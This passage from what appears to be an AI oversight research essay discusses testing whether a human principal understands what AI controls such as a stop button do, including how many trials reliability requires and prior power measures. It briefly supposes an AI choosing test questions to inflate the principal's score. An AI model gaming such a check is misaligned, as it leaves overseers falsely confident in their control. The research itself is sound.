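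The result would supply the list of goals the principal knows how to reach, which the logics of ability require. It could also replace the guesswork in a goal-conditioned policy, at least for simple choices, since someone who knows what each button does will usually press the right one. She could still press the wrong one by mistake, so the AI would need a separate estimate of how often she does.

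Testing a principal's predictions takes many trials where reliability matters most. If she correctly predicts the effect of a stop button in ten different situations, she could still be wrong in about a quarter of such situations, at the usual 95% confidence limit. To show that she is right at least 99% of the time, she would need about 300 correct predictions in a row. She would have to start again whenever the AI changed what the button did.

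The questions also have to cover the right effects. The principal might correctly predict that a button stops the program but not know that it also erases the log. If the AI chose the questions, it could raise her score by asking only about effects she already understood, so someone else would have to choose them.

None of the power measures discussed so far bases its model of the principal on a test like this. Heitzig and Potham's formula could use the results, because it works with any goal-conditioned policy. But their experiment used a simulated person whose behaviour the robot learned by observation. Myers and colleagues' assistants estimated the information in a person's actions without checking whether she knew what those actions would do.
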